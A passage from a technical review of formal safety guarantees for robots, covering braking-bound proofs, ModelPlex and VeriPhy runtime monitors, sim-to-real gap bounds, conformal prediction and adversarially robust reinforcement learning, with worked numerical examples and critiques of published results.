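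Separate theorems in the article deal with errors in the robot's measured position and speed. Each extends the model that assumes perfect hardware, so none covers a robot that has weak brakes and also misjudges its position.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, handle steering explicitly. Their robot follows a plan made of lines and arcs, and they widen each one into a band to allow for imperfect actuation and for differences between the model's simple physics and the real vehicle's. They prove that the robot stays within the band and keeps to the speed limit when it reaches each waypoint. Avoiding collisions then depends on the planner choosing bands that contain no obstacles. Because a robot that never moved could count as safe, they also prove that the robot can always still reach its next waypoint as long as it is moving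 forward and has not passed that waypoint.

### Brakes weaker than the bound

If the true braking fraction d falls below D, the theorem no longer applies. The robot won't necessarily crash, because it rarely uses the whole safety margin. But if it starts braking for a wall at the last permitted moment, at speed u, it hits the wall at a speed of

u × √(1 − d/D).

For the robot above, u is 2.1 metres per second and D is 0.8. With d = 0.75 it hits the wall at 0.53 metres per second, and with d = 0.5 at 1.29. In the first case, the brakes are only 6 per cent weaker than assumed, but the robot keeps a quarter of its speed because 6 per cent of its kinetic energy remains and speed is proportional to the square root of energy.

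Mitsch and colleagues note that an engineer can take a bound from a probability distribution, for example at two standard deviations, which turns the guarantee into a probability of safety. Two standard deviations are too few for brakes, because if braking force follows a bell curve, the force will fall below that bound in about 2.3 per cent of stops. A robot that makes 100 independent emergency stops would have only a 10 per cent chance of staying above it every time.

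### Monitors derived from the proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) turns a verified model into a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the robot's behaviour still matches the model.

The derivation starts from the logical statement that some run of the model leads from the previous sensor values to the current ones. An onboard computer can't evaluate this statement quickly, because it involves differential equations and open choices. Before the robot is used, a theorem prover converts the statement into plain inequalities that imply it, and proves that the conversion is correct. The robot then only has to insert numbers into these inequalities. Because the conversion is automatic, it also avoids copying errors like those in the tables.

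Mitsch and Platzer illustrate the method with a water tank of capacity m, current level x and net inflow f, which can be at most 1 litre per second in either direction. The monitor checks that f lies between −1 and (m − x)/T, that the new level equals the old one plus f times the elapsed time, that the level is never negative, and that no more than T seconds have passed. Checking only whether the tank has overflowed would detect the problem too late to prevent it.

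ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor:

- A controller monitor checks each command before the robot carries it out. If the model would not allow the command, the robot uses a fallback action from the verified model instead, which for the ground robot is full braking.
- A model monitor compares successive sensor readings and detects motion that the model can't explain.
- A prediction monitor checks whether a deviation of limited size could make the next state unsafe, and triggers the fallback before that happens.

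An older design called Simplex also switches from an untrusted controller to a trusted one. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs in that its monitors are proved correct and check physical behaviour as well as the controller's decisions. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

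### From the proof to machine code

A correct monitor can still fail if a programmer implements it badly or the computer rounds a number incorrectly. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built VeriPhy, a set of tools that extends the proof to the executable program. VeriPhy wraps the robot's ordinary controller in a loop that checks each proposed command, substitutes the fallback if necessary, sends the command to the motors, reads the sensors and checks that the motion fits the model.

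Computers can't store most real numbers exactly, so the program represents each quantity by a lower and an upper limit, both whole numbers. If the limits leave a comparison undecided, the program treats the check as failed. A verified compiler then translates the program into machine code.

The guarantee still depends on some unproved parts, which Bohrer and colleagues list as the cores of two theorem provers, a parser and the software that solves arithmetic problems. They also assume that the sensor and motor drivers work as specified. If a wheel doesn't turn as commanded, the monitor has to detect the error from sensor readings.

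The check on motion must also tolerate harmless deviations. If the model predicts that the robot moves 5 centimetres but a wheel slips and it moves only 4, an exact comparison would raise an alarm. VeriPhy instead checks a looser condition, taken from the proof's invariant, that enough room remains for the robot to continue at its present speed until the next decision.

The team tested the program on a GoPiGo3, a small educational robot with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second. Its laser distance sensor had an error of up to 3 centimetres. A decision took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because the sensor's driver was slow. The model lets the robot keep driving only if the obstacle is at least 0.22 × 25 = 5.5 centimetres away. It also assumes that the robot stops instantly, but the real one needs about 2.5 centimetres to stop from top speed, so the team built that margin into the measured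 distance.

In each test, the robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove straight at it. One controller stopped the robot in time by itself, without violating the monitor. Another suddenly accelerated to top speed near the obstacle, which triggered the fallback. The robot began its emergency stop about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle and came to rest about 2.6 centimetres away. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it. In simulation, the check on motion tolerated small disturbances but detected large ones and obstacles that moved faster than the model allowed.

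Bohrer and colleagues do not report intervention rates for the physical robot, so their tests show that the monitor can stop a faulty controller but not how often it would interrupt ordinary driving.

The reaction time T needs the same care as the brakes, because one late decision breaks the model's assumptions. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) includes such limits in the model. For an industrial robot arm, it requires a fixed control cycle, a maximum communication bus delay and a maximum energy use per cycle. Verification then includes checking that the controller never misses a deadline. *From Timed Automata to Go* also combines verified models with generated code and runtime monitoring. It starts from timed automata, models with explicit clocks, and addresses systems that include older, unverified software. The project page *Verified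 Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes a successor to VeriPhy, based on constructive hybrid games, that is meant to be more robust and support a wider range of models.

### How often the monitors found a violation

The 2019 study of waypoint following does report rates, but for a car in the AirSim simulator. The tolerance was 1 metre. The team compared a crude controller that only steers hard left or hard right, three versions of a controller that steers in proportion to the error, and amateur human drivers. These are the failure rates of the check on motion:

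| Track | Hard left or right | Proportional, version 1 | Proportional, version 3 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns, medium speed | 36.8% | 8.2% | 14% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns, low speed | 18.6% | 4.0% | 11% | 21.1% |
| Wide curves, high speed | Did not finish | 66% | 66% | 48% |

The check on commands failed much less often, at most 4.7 per cent of the time, so most violations came from the car's motion rather than from commands that the model forbids. Bohrer and colleagues attribute the violations to AirSim's physics, which is more complicated than the model's, to the car drifting off its path at high speed, and to rough steering by the crude controller. On the first two tracks, version 3 drove faster than version 1 and violated the model more often.

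No run broke the safety property. But the team's statement that the formal guarantees apply "most of the time" is not true of the fast track, where the check failed in two thirds of cases for every proportional controller they tried. The proportional controllers also averaged 29.5 metres per second, which is hard to reconcile with braking at full force after each of those failures. Perhaps the car did not carry out the fallback every time.

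### A timid robot or an irrelevant proof

These results illustrate a general objection to worst-case bounds. A bound wide enough to cover everything the hardware might do forces the robot to drive very slowly, but with a narrow bound the robot will often be outside the model, where the proof doesn't apply.

The safe-distance condition shows how much speed a wide bound costs. The table gives the highest speed at which a robot may still choose to accelerate, with A and b at 1 m/s² and T at 0.05 seconds:

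| Guaranteed braking fraction D | Stationary obstacle, 1.25 m away | Obstacle moving at up to 1 m/s, 1.25 m away | Same moving obstacle, 0.25 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| 0.8 | 1.33 m/s | 0.64 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| 0.5 | 1.04 m/s | 0.43 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| 0.2 | 0.65 m/s | 0.16 m/s | May not accelerate |

The robot has to drive 30 per cent slower near a stationary obstacle to allow for brakes at half strength. If the obstacle might rush towards it, the reduction is 48 per cent, even with perfect brakes. Much of the slowdown therefore comes from pessimistic assumptions about other people and vehicles, which better brakes would only partly offset.

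Mitsch and colleagues reply that their theorems hold for all values of the parameters, so nobody has to choose one bound for every situation. An engineer can enter the braking power available on the current terrain, or a lower V while only slow obstacles are around. They also prove less crude conditions. One uses the acceleration the robot actually chooses instead of the maximum, so the robot can slow down gently where the basic model would force it to brake hard. These refinements are again separate theorems that assume perfect brakes, and the article doesn't combine them with the theorem about D.

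Changing the bound during a drive also requires the robot to know about slippery ground in advance. A robot at 2 metres per second that assumes D = 0.8 may be 1.6 metres from a wall when it reaches a wet patch where D is 0.5. It then needs 2.0 metres to stop, so lowering D at that point is too late. The robot has to slow down before it reaches the patch.

ModelPlex provides another answer, because a monitor at least detects when a narrow bound is wrong. Bohrer and colleagues add that their monitor helps developers find and reduce the remaining violations, but they accept an inherent trade-off between staying within the model and driving fast. A developer could also set the tolerance from measured differences between the model and the real vehicle instead of choosing a round number.

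### After the bound has failed

A monitor that replaces bad commands can't compensate for brakes that are weaker than the model assumes. In the example with the wall, the robot begins to brake at 2.1 metres per second with 1.38 metres left. The model predicts that it loses between 0.16 and 0.20 metres per second in the first tenth of a second. If the true braking fraction is 0.5, it loses only 0.10 metres per second. A monitor with an accurate speed sensor detects this immediately and triggers the fallback, which is full braking. But the robot is already braking as hard as it can, and it needs 2.0 metres to stop with only 1.17 metres left.

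Bohrer and colleagues kept their fallback simple by having it only brake, although steering away might still prevent the crash. In VeriPhy, a failed check on motion ends the verified loop and returns control to ordinary code, which can attempt a recovery that nobody has proved safe. More generally, Mitsch and Platzer's fallback is guaranteed to work only if the real system's deviation from the model has a known bound. Otherwise, it is the earliest possible attempt to reduce the danger. A prediction monitor could have made the robot brake sooner only if its designer had allowed for a braking fraction of 0.5, which slows the robot much as a lower D would.

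Weak brakes are much less dangerous if the robot detects them early. If it brakes hard once at the start of a shift, with five metres of empty floor ahead, the monitor raises the same alarm while there is still time to lower D and drive more slowly.

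## Simulators whose error is measured against real robots

In the ground-robot proof, the engineer had to choose what braking force to assume. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured a comparable limit on hardware. They gave the same commands to a robot and a simple simulator, recorded how far apart the two ended up, and took the largest difference as a bound. They then tested their controller in a simulator that adds random errors up to that bound at every step.

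### The largest error in 600 trials

The simulator is a unicycle model, which tracks a robot's position and heading and assumes the robot carries out every command exactly. The team compared this model with a wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a remote-access laboratory at Georgia Tech, and with a four-legged robot whose walking controller converts a commanded speed and turning rate into leg movements.

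Each trial began when the robot came within 10 centimetres of a random waypoint. The team recorded the robot's state, issued a random command, and recorded the state again one model step later. A step lasted 0.033 seconds for the wheeled robot and 0.1 seconds for the legged one. The simulation gap for each trial was the distance between the state the robot reached and the state the model predicted from the same starting state.

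The bound Λ is the largest gap observed in N independent trials. If a fraction ε of all possible trials have gaps above some level, the chance that none of the N trials exceeds that level is (1 − ε)ᴺ. Therefore, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, a new trial has a gap of at most Λ with probability at least 1 − ε.

For the wheeled robot, 600 trials gave Λ = 0.198. Since 0.995⁶⁰⁰ = 0.049, this bound covers at least 99.5 per cent of trials with 95 per cent confidence. The legged robot had only 100 trials, which lowers the coverage to 97 per cent at the same confidence. Akella and colleagues then collected 2,400 trials on the wheeled robot, and 0.198 was above 99.5 per cent of the gaps. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the noise, provided new trials come from the same random procedure as the old ones.

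### Random errors inside the bound

The disturbed simulator moves the model one step and then adds an error drawn uniformly from all errors of size Λ or less. The controllers had to steer the wheeled robot through random layouts of ten fixed obstacles and three other moving robots, and the legged robot through random layouts of five fixed obstacles.

The team tested at least ten controllers for each robot until one showed a success rate of at least 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Trying ten candidates weakens such a test, as repeated sampling did for the drone, but another 20,000 simulated runs of the chosen controllers removed most of that doubt. Without tuning, the controllers then succeeded on hardware in all 40 runs of the wheeled robot and all 10 of the legged one. These results are compatible with failure rates of up to 7 and 26 per cent respectively.

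The weakest assumption is that errors are uniformly distributed within the bound, since the trials show only that the real error usually lies within it. With a bound of 1 centimetre per step, a constant drift from unequal wheels can take a robot a metre off course in 100 uncorrected steps, whereas uniform random errors typically add up to about 6 centimetres. A controller could therefore pass the simulated test and fail on such a robot, even if no error exceeded the bound. Akella and colleagues accordingly claim only that a controller with a high success rate in the disturbed simulator should "likely" do well on hardware.

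Testing against the worst error at every step would solve this, but their bound is too loose for that. The gap combines a position error in metres with a heading error in radians. The wheeled robot drives at most 0.2 × 0.033 = 0.0066 metres in a step, so most of the 0.198 is presumably heading error, equivalent to about 11 degrees. But the disturbance can also shift the robot's position by up to 19.8 centimetres in a step, 30 times as far as the robot can drive in that time. If these shifts were always towards the nearest obstacle, no controller could prevent a collision.

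### From one step to a whole run

A test run lasted up to 200 steps. If each step independently has a 0.995 probability of staying within the bound, the probability that all 200 do is 0.37. For the legged robot, with a per-step probability of 0.97, it is 0.002. An error above the bound need not cause a crash, but the bound no longer describes that run. To guarantee that all 200 steps stay within the bound with probability 0.95, however the errors are correlated, each step may exceed it with probability at most 0.00025. Showing this would take about 12,000 trials instead of 600.

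The states in the trials also differ from those in a run. A controller in use may reverse a fast turn halfway through, when motor lag matters most, and trials that start at a waypoint may rarely include such moments. Another controller would visit different states, and the 99.5 per cent figure may not hold for states outside the trials.

Comparing whole runs avoids adding up steps. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) did this with a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. Each run was scored by how well the robot kept to a commanded speed between −0.2 and 0.3 metres per second. A positive score meant that the robot avoided overshooting in the first half second and stayed close to the commanded speed for the next second. The sim-to-real gap is the largest expected difference between simulated and real scores over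 all commanded speeds. An algorithm estimated it by repeatedly choosing the speed at which a large difference still seemed possible.

The gap was 0.105 in the laboratory and 0.127 on a ramp of about 4 degrees, so a bound from the laboratory would have been too small outdoors. The gaps on grass and lightly sanded ground were almost the same. The worst score in simulation was 0.014, a narrow pass. Subtracting the laboratory gap gives a lower limit of −0.091 for the real robot, and its worst laboratory run did fail, with a score of −0.045. The team think falling battery voltage was the likely cause, because the robot gradually became unable to reach its top forward speed. A gap measured on a full battery would therefore have been too small later the same day, even on the same floor.

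### A bound for every state and command

A single bound has to cover the worst state and the worst command everywhere. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, replace it with a simulation gap function γ, which can vary with both. For each component i of the state, such as position or heading, the function must satisfy

|f̂ᵢ(x, u) − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u)

for every state x and command u. Here f is the next state according to a simple mathematical model, and f̂ is the next state according to a detailed simulator. Neither is a physical robot. The method assumes that the simulator is close to reality, and an engineer who doubts this has to measure a second gap, between simulator and robot, and add it to γ.

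To fit the function, the team first choose its form, for instance a quadratic with unknown coefficients. They then run the model and the simulator from a grid of sampled states with every available command. The optimisation finds the coefficients that minimise the function's maximum while keeping the function at or above the observed gap at every sample.

The bound must also cover the states between the samples. Suppose every state lies within a distance ε of a sample, and that per unit of distance the gap changes by at most L₁ and the fitted function by at most L₂. Between any state and its nearest sample, the gap then changes by at most L₁ε and the fitted function by at most L₂ε. Since the fitted function is at least as large as the gap at every sample, adding (L₁ + L₂)ε to it gives a bound that holds at every state.

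Sangeerth and colleagues describe this guarantee as 100 per cent correct, in contrast to Akella and colleagues' probabilistic statement. But it is only as certain as L₁, which Sangeerth and colleagues estimate from data. Where a wheel starts to slip or a foot touches the ground, the gap may jump within a tiny distance, and then no moderate value of L₁ is valid.

The first test was a pendulum that had to stay within a range of angles. A square grid fine enough for an ε of 0.0022 has about 41,000 states, so testing 25 possible torques in each state requires about a million comparisons. Collecting the data and fitting the function took 1.9 hours in the PyBullet simulator. This would be infeasible on hardware, because someone would have to put the machine into each of those states. A coarser grid reduces precision. With an ε five times as large, the highest bound on angular velocity rose from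 0.056 to 0.203.

In the second test, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot had to reach a target in the Gazebo simulator. In both tests, a controller designed for the simple model alone failed in the detailed simulator, but one designed with γ succeeded.

### What the variation gains

A constant bound might have done nearly as well. The optimisation minimises the function's maximum, and a constant equal to the largest observed gap already has the lowest possible maximum. The objective does not favour a bound that is smaller where the gap is smaller, whereas minimising the average would.

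Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, use a neural network for γ, so that nobody has to guess the right form of the function. They tested it on a Mecanum robot, whose wheels let it drive sideways, and on a pendulum. These papers do not compare their functions with constant bounds, but the published figures are enough to calculate one:

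| One-step bound | Varying, on average | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot, position along one axis | 0.063 m | 0.070 m |
| Pendulum, angular velocity | 0.059 rad/s | 0.066 rad/s |
| Mecanum robot, position along one axis | at least 0.197 m | 0.135 m |

Letting the bound vary lowers it by about a tenth in the first two cases but raises it for the Mecanum robot. Sangeerth and Jagtap allow the network's output to change by up to 10 per unit of distance, which adds 0.172 metres to the bound to cover unsampled points. The gap's own rate of change adds another 0.025, so the bound is 0.197 metres even where the network's output is zero. A constant doesn't change between samples, so only the 0.025 is added to the largest fitted value, 0.11, giving a bound of 0.135 metres. The network took a day and a half of data collection and computing.

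Two of the published functions also have more basic problems. The pendulum's bound on angular velocity becomes negative at angles below about −0.18 radians, but a limit on an absolute difference cannot be negative. The bound is positive over the range in which the pendulum had to stay, so the fit may have covered only that range.

The TurtleBot's error bound is too large to support a guarantee. The robot moves at most 1 centimetre in a step of 0.01 seconds, but the bound allows an error of about 6 centimetres in any direction. Such errors could carry the robot into an obstacle faster than it could drive away. The controller that worked in Gazebo must have come from either different figures, a longer step or a weaker check.

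### A simulator with random outcomes

Gazebo can produce a different result each time it runs the same commands, and the first gap function did not account for this variation. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) took a TurtleBot controller designed with that function and ran it 1,000 times from one starting point. The robot collided in 44 of those runs.

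Their stochastic version bounds the difference between the model's next state and the simulator's average next state. They repeat each combination of state and command 1,000 times and average the results. The optimisation is the same as before, with an extra margin for the error in the average. This margin comes from Chebyshev's inequality, by which the average of n results misses the true mean by more than δ with probability at most V/(nδ²), where V is a limit on the variance of one result. A further margin covers unsampled states. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point, for which the team give a guarantee of 95.95 per cent.

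The runs are better evidence than the guarantee. Chebyshev's inequality applies to one combination of state and command at a time, but the bound has to hold for all combinations at once, and the chances of error add up, as they did for the drone's transition probabilities. Even for a single combination, the article's variance limit gives about 57 per cent, not 95.95 per cent.

The sampling requirement is also hard to reconcile with the 8.7 hours that data collection took. Covering all positions and headings as finely as stated, with 1,000 repeats of each of the 441 commands, would take at least 2 trillion simulated steps. About 80 million would be enough if the team varied only the heading, because an empty floor is the same everywhere.

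A bound on the average also gives little information about individual runs. If a robot passes a wall at an average distance of 20 centimetres with a standard deviation of 15, its average path is safe, but about 9 per cent of runs hit the wall. One-step averages don't determine the average path either. If half the runs veer 60 degrees left and half 60 degrees right, the average heading is straight ahead, but the robots advance only half as far as one that drives straight. Sangeerth and colleagues call the average path a practical approximation and leave individual paths and measurements on real robots for later work. The new function's position bound is 0.112 metres, nearly twice the old one, so the drop from 44 collisions to none may simply come from keeping further away from obstacles.

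### Ranking past errors

Conformal prediction also turns past errors into a bound, but it doesn't need a limit on the rate of change or a model of the noise. Suppose an engineer has recorded 99 errors and wants a bound that covers the next one with probability 0.9. If all 100 errors are drawn independently from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. So with probability at least 0.9, it is no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. In general, with m recorded errors and an allowed miss rate of ε, the bound is the recorded error with rank (m + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

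The largest of Akella's 600 gaps is a bound of this kind. By the ranking argument, it covers the next gap with probability 600/601, or 0.998, averaged over all the sets of 600 trials that the team might have collected. The team's own figure of 0.995 is lower because it has to hold for 95 per cent of those sets.

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, use the method to bound whole runs. A neural network predicts the complete path from the starting state. For each recorded run, they compute the error in every component of the state at every time step, scale these errors to make them comparable, and keep the largest. Ranking the runs by their largest scaled error gives a bound that holds for all steps at once.

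Bounding a single score per run requires much less data than bounding each error separately. For a run of 50 steps with three state components, separate bounds would have to divide an allowed miss rate of 0.05 among 150 errors, so each bound would need at least 2,999 recorded runs. A bound on a single score needs at least 19, but with so few runs it equals the largest score and may be very wide.

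Conformal bounds can also vary with state and action. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) controls robots through a model learned from camera images. A learned function estimates the likely size and direction of the model's error for each state and action, and conformal prediction then scales all the estimates by a common factor. If a robot's error is typically 1 centimetre when it drives straight and 4 when it turns, the bound can be about four times as wide in turns. Poor estimates make the bounds wider than necessary but do not invalidate the average coverage.

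### Coverage when conditions shift

The coverage is an average over all the conditions in the data. Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, show how misleading that average can be. They simulated a research vehicle with four separately steered and driven wheels, in 33,300 runs on road shapes measured in Braunschweig, often with weakened or failed actuators. Their predictor estimates how far the vehicle will stray sideways from its planned path, with a target coverage of 90 per cent:

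| | All roads | Straighter roads | Curvier roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calibration for all roads | 90.8% | 94.3% | 84.8% |
| Separate calibration for each group | 90.6% | 90.5% | 90.8% |

With a single calibration, the same vehicle would exceed its predicted range about 15 per cent of the time instead of 10 if it drove only on the curvier roads. Calibrating each group separately corrects this, but only for differences the engineer thought of and sampled. Reuter and colleagues make no claim for conditions outside their data or for a real vehicle.

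The ranking argument fails altogether when data come from a simulator and the real robot behaves differently from the simulated one. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes this failure as "silent" in a system that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from images. Bounds calibrated on synthetic images are too small for real ones, but they still look plausible.

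Hashemi and colleagues allow for a shift by assuming a limit τ on its size. If τ is a total variation distance, the engineer has to use a higher rank among the recorded errors, at the fraction (1 + 1/m)(1 − ε + τ), where m is the number of runs and ε is the allowed miss rate. With 1,000 runs, an allowed miss rate of 0.10 and a τ of 0.04, that is roughly the 94th percentile instead of the 90th. If τ is 0.10 or more, the method gives no bound, because behaviour that the simulator never produces could cause all the allowed misses. The user supplies τ, and checking it takes runs on the real robot.

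A new controller can also cause a shift, even if an engineer used the bound to design it. Suppose the model's errors stay below 5 centimetres while a cautious controller drives the robot at 0.5 metres per second. An engineer relies on that bound to let the robot drive faster and closer to obstacles, but the errors grow with speed, so the bound no longer holds. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses this by changing the controller in stages. Before each change, the method calculates how much the new controller could increase the model's error and enlarges the bound to match.

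Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the error bound during operation to account for unplanned changes, such as a draining battery. It widens the bound after an error exceeds it and narrows the bound after an error that doesn't. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses such a bound to block actions that might lead to an unsafe next state. Its safety result assumes that errors exceed the bound at close to the target rate while conditions change. A sudden change can break that assumption because the bound widens only after errors have exceeded it.

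Where real trials are practical, an engineer can also skip the bound on motion and estimate how well the robot performs its task. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) combines real trials with simulator results to estimate this performance for a mobile manipulator, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Its estimated ranges were on average about half as wide as those of nine other methods. Some of the robot data had no matching simulators, so the team used synthetic simulators for those cases. Such a range holds only for the controller and conditions in the trials.

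## Learned controllers trained to tolerate altered actions

One way to get a controller that works despite action errors is to disturb the robot's actions while the controller is learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and changes its policy to raise the expected total reward. For robots with many joints or cameras, the policy is usually a neural network. If the simulator carries out every command exactly, the program may learn to depend on that precision, for example by passing corners with only a centimetre to spare.

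### Two models of an altered action

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defined two ways of disturbing actions. Both use an adversary, an imaginary opponent that tries to minimise the total reward, and a number α between 0 and 1 that sets the adversary's strength.

In the replacement model, the adversary's action replaces the robot's with probability α at each step. If the robot's policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a|s), and the adversary picks it with probability π̄(a|s), the robot executes a with probability

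(1 − α)π(a|s) + απ̄(a|s).

In the blending model, the adversary alters every action slightly. If the robot commands a and the adversary picks ā, the robot executes

(1 − α)a + αā.

Suppose a steering command runs from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right), and α = 0.1. Under the replacement model, a robot that commands hard right gets it with probability 0.9, and otherwise the adversary can turn it hard left. Under the blending model, the same command always produces steering of at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

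Tessler and colleagues relate replacement to sudden pushes and blending to steady forces, such as the extra weight of a heavier robot. Blending with α = 0.1 also covers every braking fraction from 0.8 to 1 in the ground-robot proof. The replacement model represents lasting faults poorly because it replaces each action independently of the others. A jammed wheel would affect ten actions in a row, but with α = 0.1 the probability of ten consecutive replacements is one in ten billion.

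Under either model, a policy's value is the lowest expected total reward that any adversary can cause. In the replacement model, some deterministic policy is always optimal, because the robot's choice has either its full effect or none. In the blending model, a random policy can do better than any deterministic one. Suppose the reward is the square of the executed action and α is 0.1. If the robot always commands 1, the adversary picks −1 and the reward is 0.8² = 0.64. If the robot tosses a coin between 1 and −1, and the adversary must choose before seeing the result, the expected reward is at least 0.9² = 0.81. Randomness did not help the packing robot because it had no opponent to exploit a predictable choice.

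### A short path beside a drop

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give an equation for the best achievable value of a state in the replacement model:

(1 − α) × (value of the best action) + α × (value of the worst action).

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two paths. The short one takes four steps beside a drop and pays 96 if the robot completes it, but nothing if the robot falls. The long one takes ten steps away from the drop and pays 90, and disturbances there are assumed to be harmless. On the short path, the adversary's worst action is always to push the robot over the edge. One step from the end, the value is therefore 96(1 − α), and each earlier step multiplies it by 1 − α again:

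| Steps left on the short path | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | 91.2 |
| 2 | 94.1 | 86.6 |
| 3 | 93.1 | 82.3 |
| 4 | 92.2 | 78.2 |

The long path is worth 90 in both cases, so the robot should take the short path at α = 0.01 and the long one at α = 0.05. The best choice changes at an α of about 0.016.

Choosing α too low reduces performance more here than choosing it too high. Training for 0.05 when the true rate is 0.01 gives 90 instead of 92.2, while training for 0.01 when the true rate is 0.05 gives 78.2 instead of 90.

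The kind of disturbance matters as much as its rate. If a disturbance sends the robot in one of four random directions, only one of which leads over the edge, the chance of falling is 0.0125 per step at α = 0.05. The short path is then worth 96 × 0.9875⁴ = 91.3, provided the other three directions do no harm. If the disturbances instead come from a fault that lasts throughout one run in 20, the robot falls in 5 per cent of runs and the short path is worth 91.2. The short path is the better choice in both cases, so a policy trained against the adversary is too cautious.

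### Proofs for small problems

Tessler and colleagues prove that an algorithm that alternates between updating the robot's policy and the adversary's converges to the optimal value in the replacement model. The proof assumes a finite number of states and exact calculation in every round.

Liu and colleagues drop the requirement that transition probabilities be known, so their program learns from trials. It keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each action's value, and uses the optimistic one to choose the robot's actions and the pessimistic one to choose the adversary's. With high probability, the true worst-case value of the current policy lies between the two estimates, so the user gets both the policy and a certificate of how good it is.

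They also prove how much training is enough. With S states, A actions and H steps per run, the learned policy's worst-case value comes within ε of the best possible after a number of runs proportional to

SAH³/ε² + S²AH³/ε,

apart from logarithmic factors. For a problem the size of the corridor robot's, with 34 states, three commands and ten steps, an ε of 0.1 makes this expression about 45 million. A simulator might manage that many runs, but a real robot could not. The guarantee would then apply to the simulator's transition probabilities, with actions replaced independently at a rate of at most α.

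### Experiments with neural networks

For larger problems, Tessler and colleagues trained three neural networks together: an actor that controls the robot, an adversary, and a critic that estimates the total reward from each state and action. In the replacement version, the simulated robot used the adversary's action 10 per cent of the time, and the team updated the actor ten times for every update of the adversary. They chose these settings on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and reused them on other simulated robots.

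The finished controllers were tested without the adversary, for robustness to changes in the robots' mass and to random replacement of some actions. In most environments, both versions did better than controllers trained in the ordinary way. The convergence proof does not extend to neural networks.

The experiments departed from the theory. In the replacement model, it should not matter whether the actor or the adversary gets more updates, since both orders lead to the same optimal value. In practice, the controller did worse when the adversary got more updates, perhaps because the actor then got fewer in the same training time. For the blending model, the team trained only deterministic controllers, although the best policy may have to be random. These controllers were still often competitive.

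The new controllers also outperformed ordinarily trained ones when nothing disturbed them. No policy can beat the best one for undisturbed conditions, so ordinary training must have failed to find it. The adversary may have helped by forcing the robot into situations it would not otherwise have tried. When the adversary's actions replaced the controller's during training, the resulting controller beat ordinary training even without any other random exploration.

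On InvertedPendulum, where the robot balances a pole, the replacement version did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings from Hopper did not suit this task, or that the adversary was too strong for the robot to learn to balance the pole.

### Deliberate tampering

Unlike random noise, an attacker with access to the motor commands can choose when and how to change them. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) introduced several attacks of this kind, when most research on fooling learned controllers concerned their sensor inputs. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a myopic attack, which limits the disturbance at each step separately, and a look-ahead attack, which limits it over several steps together and did more damage.

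For example, suppose a robot drives ten steps, passes 4 centimetres from a drop at the seventh, and corrects any sideways shift before the next step. An attacker who can shift it by 1 centimetre at every step never pushes it over the edge. If the attacker can divide the same total of 10 centimetres between the steps in any way, it can wait for the seventh step and push the robot over with a shift of 5 centimetres.

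An attacker can also steer a robot towards a goal the attacker has chosen. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) does this with a second learned policy that alters the controller's output. The more effective version of this policy observes only that output. Controllers that often commanded the largest possible action were naturally resistant to the attack. The paper proposes training controllers to do this as a defence, although it makes their control less smooth.

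According to the 2020 survey, adversarial training can halve the success rate of a query-based attack. That may not be enough if the attacker can try again. For example, if training cuts the success rate from 80 to 40 per cent, an attacker who makes five independent attempts still has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The evidence on training controllers to tolerate altered actions is mixed. *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a controller that still performs well when its actuators are disturbed. In the query-based study, training did not make some controllers robust, possibly because the attack ruined so many runs that the controllers had nothing useful to learn from. Tessler and colleagues offered a similar explanation for their results on the pendulum.

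The guarantees for the replacement model do not cover an attacker who chooses when to replace an action. On the short path beside the drop, one replaced action is enough to cause a fall.

### Large robot models under action noise

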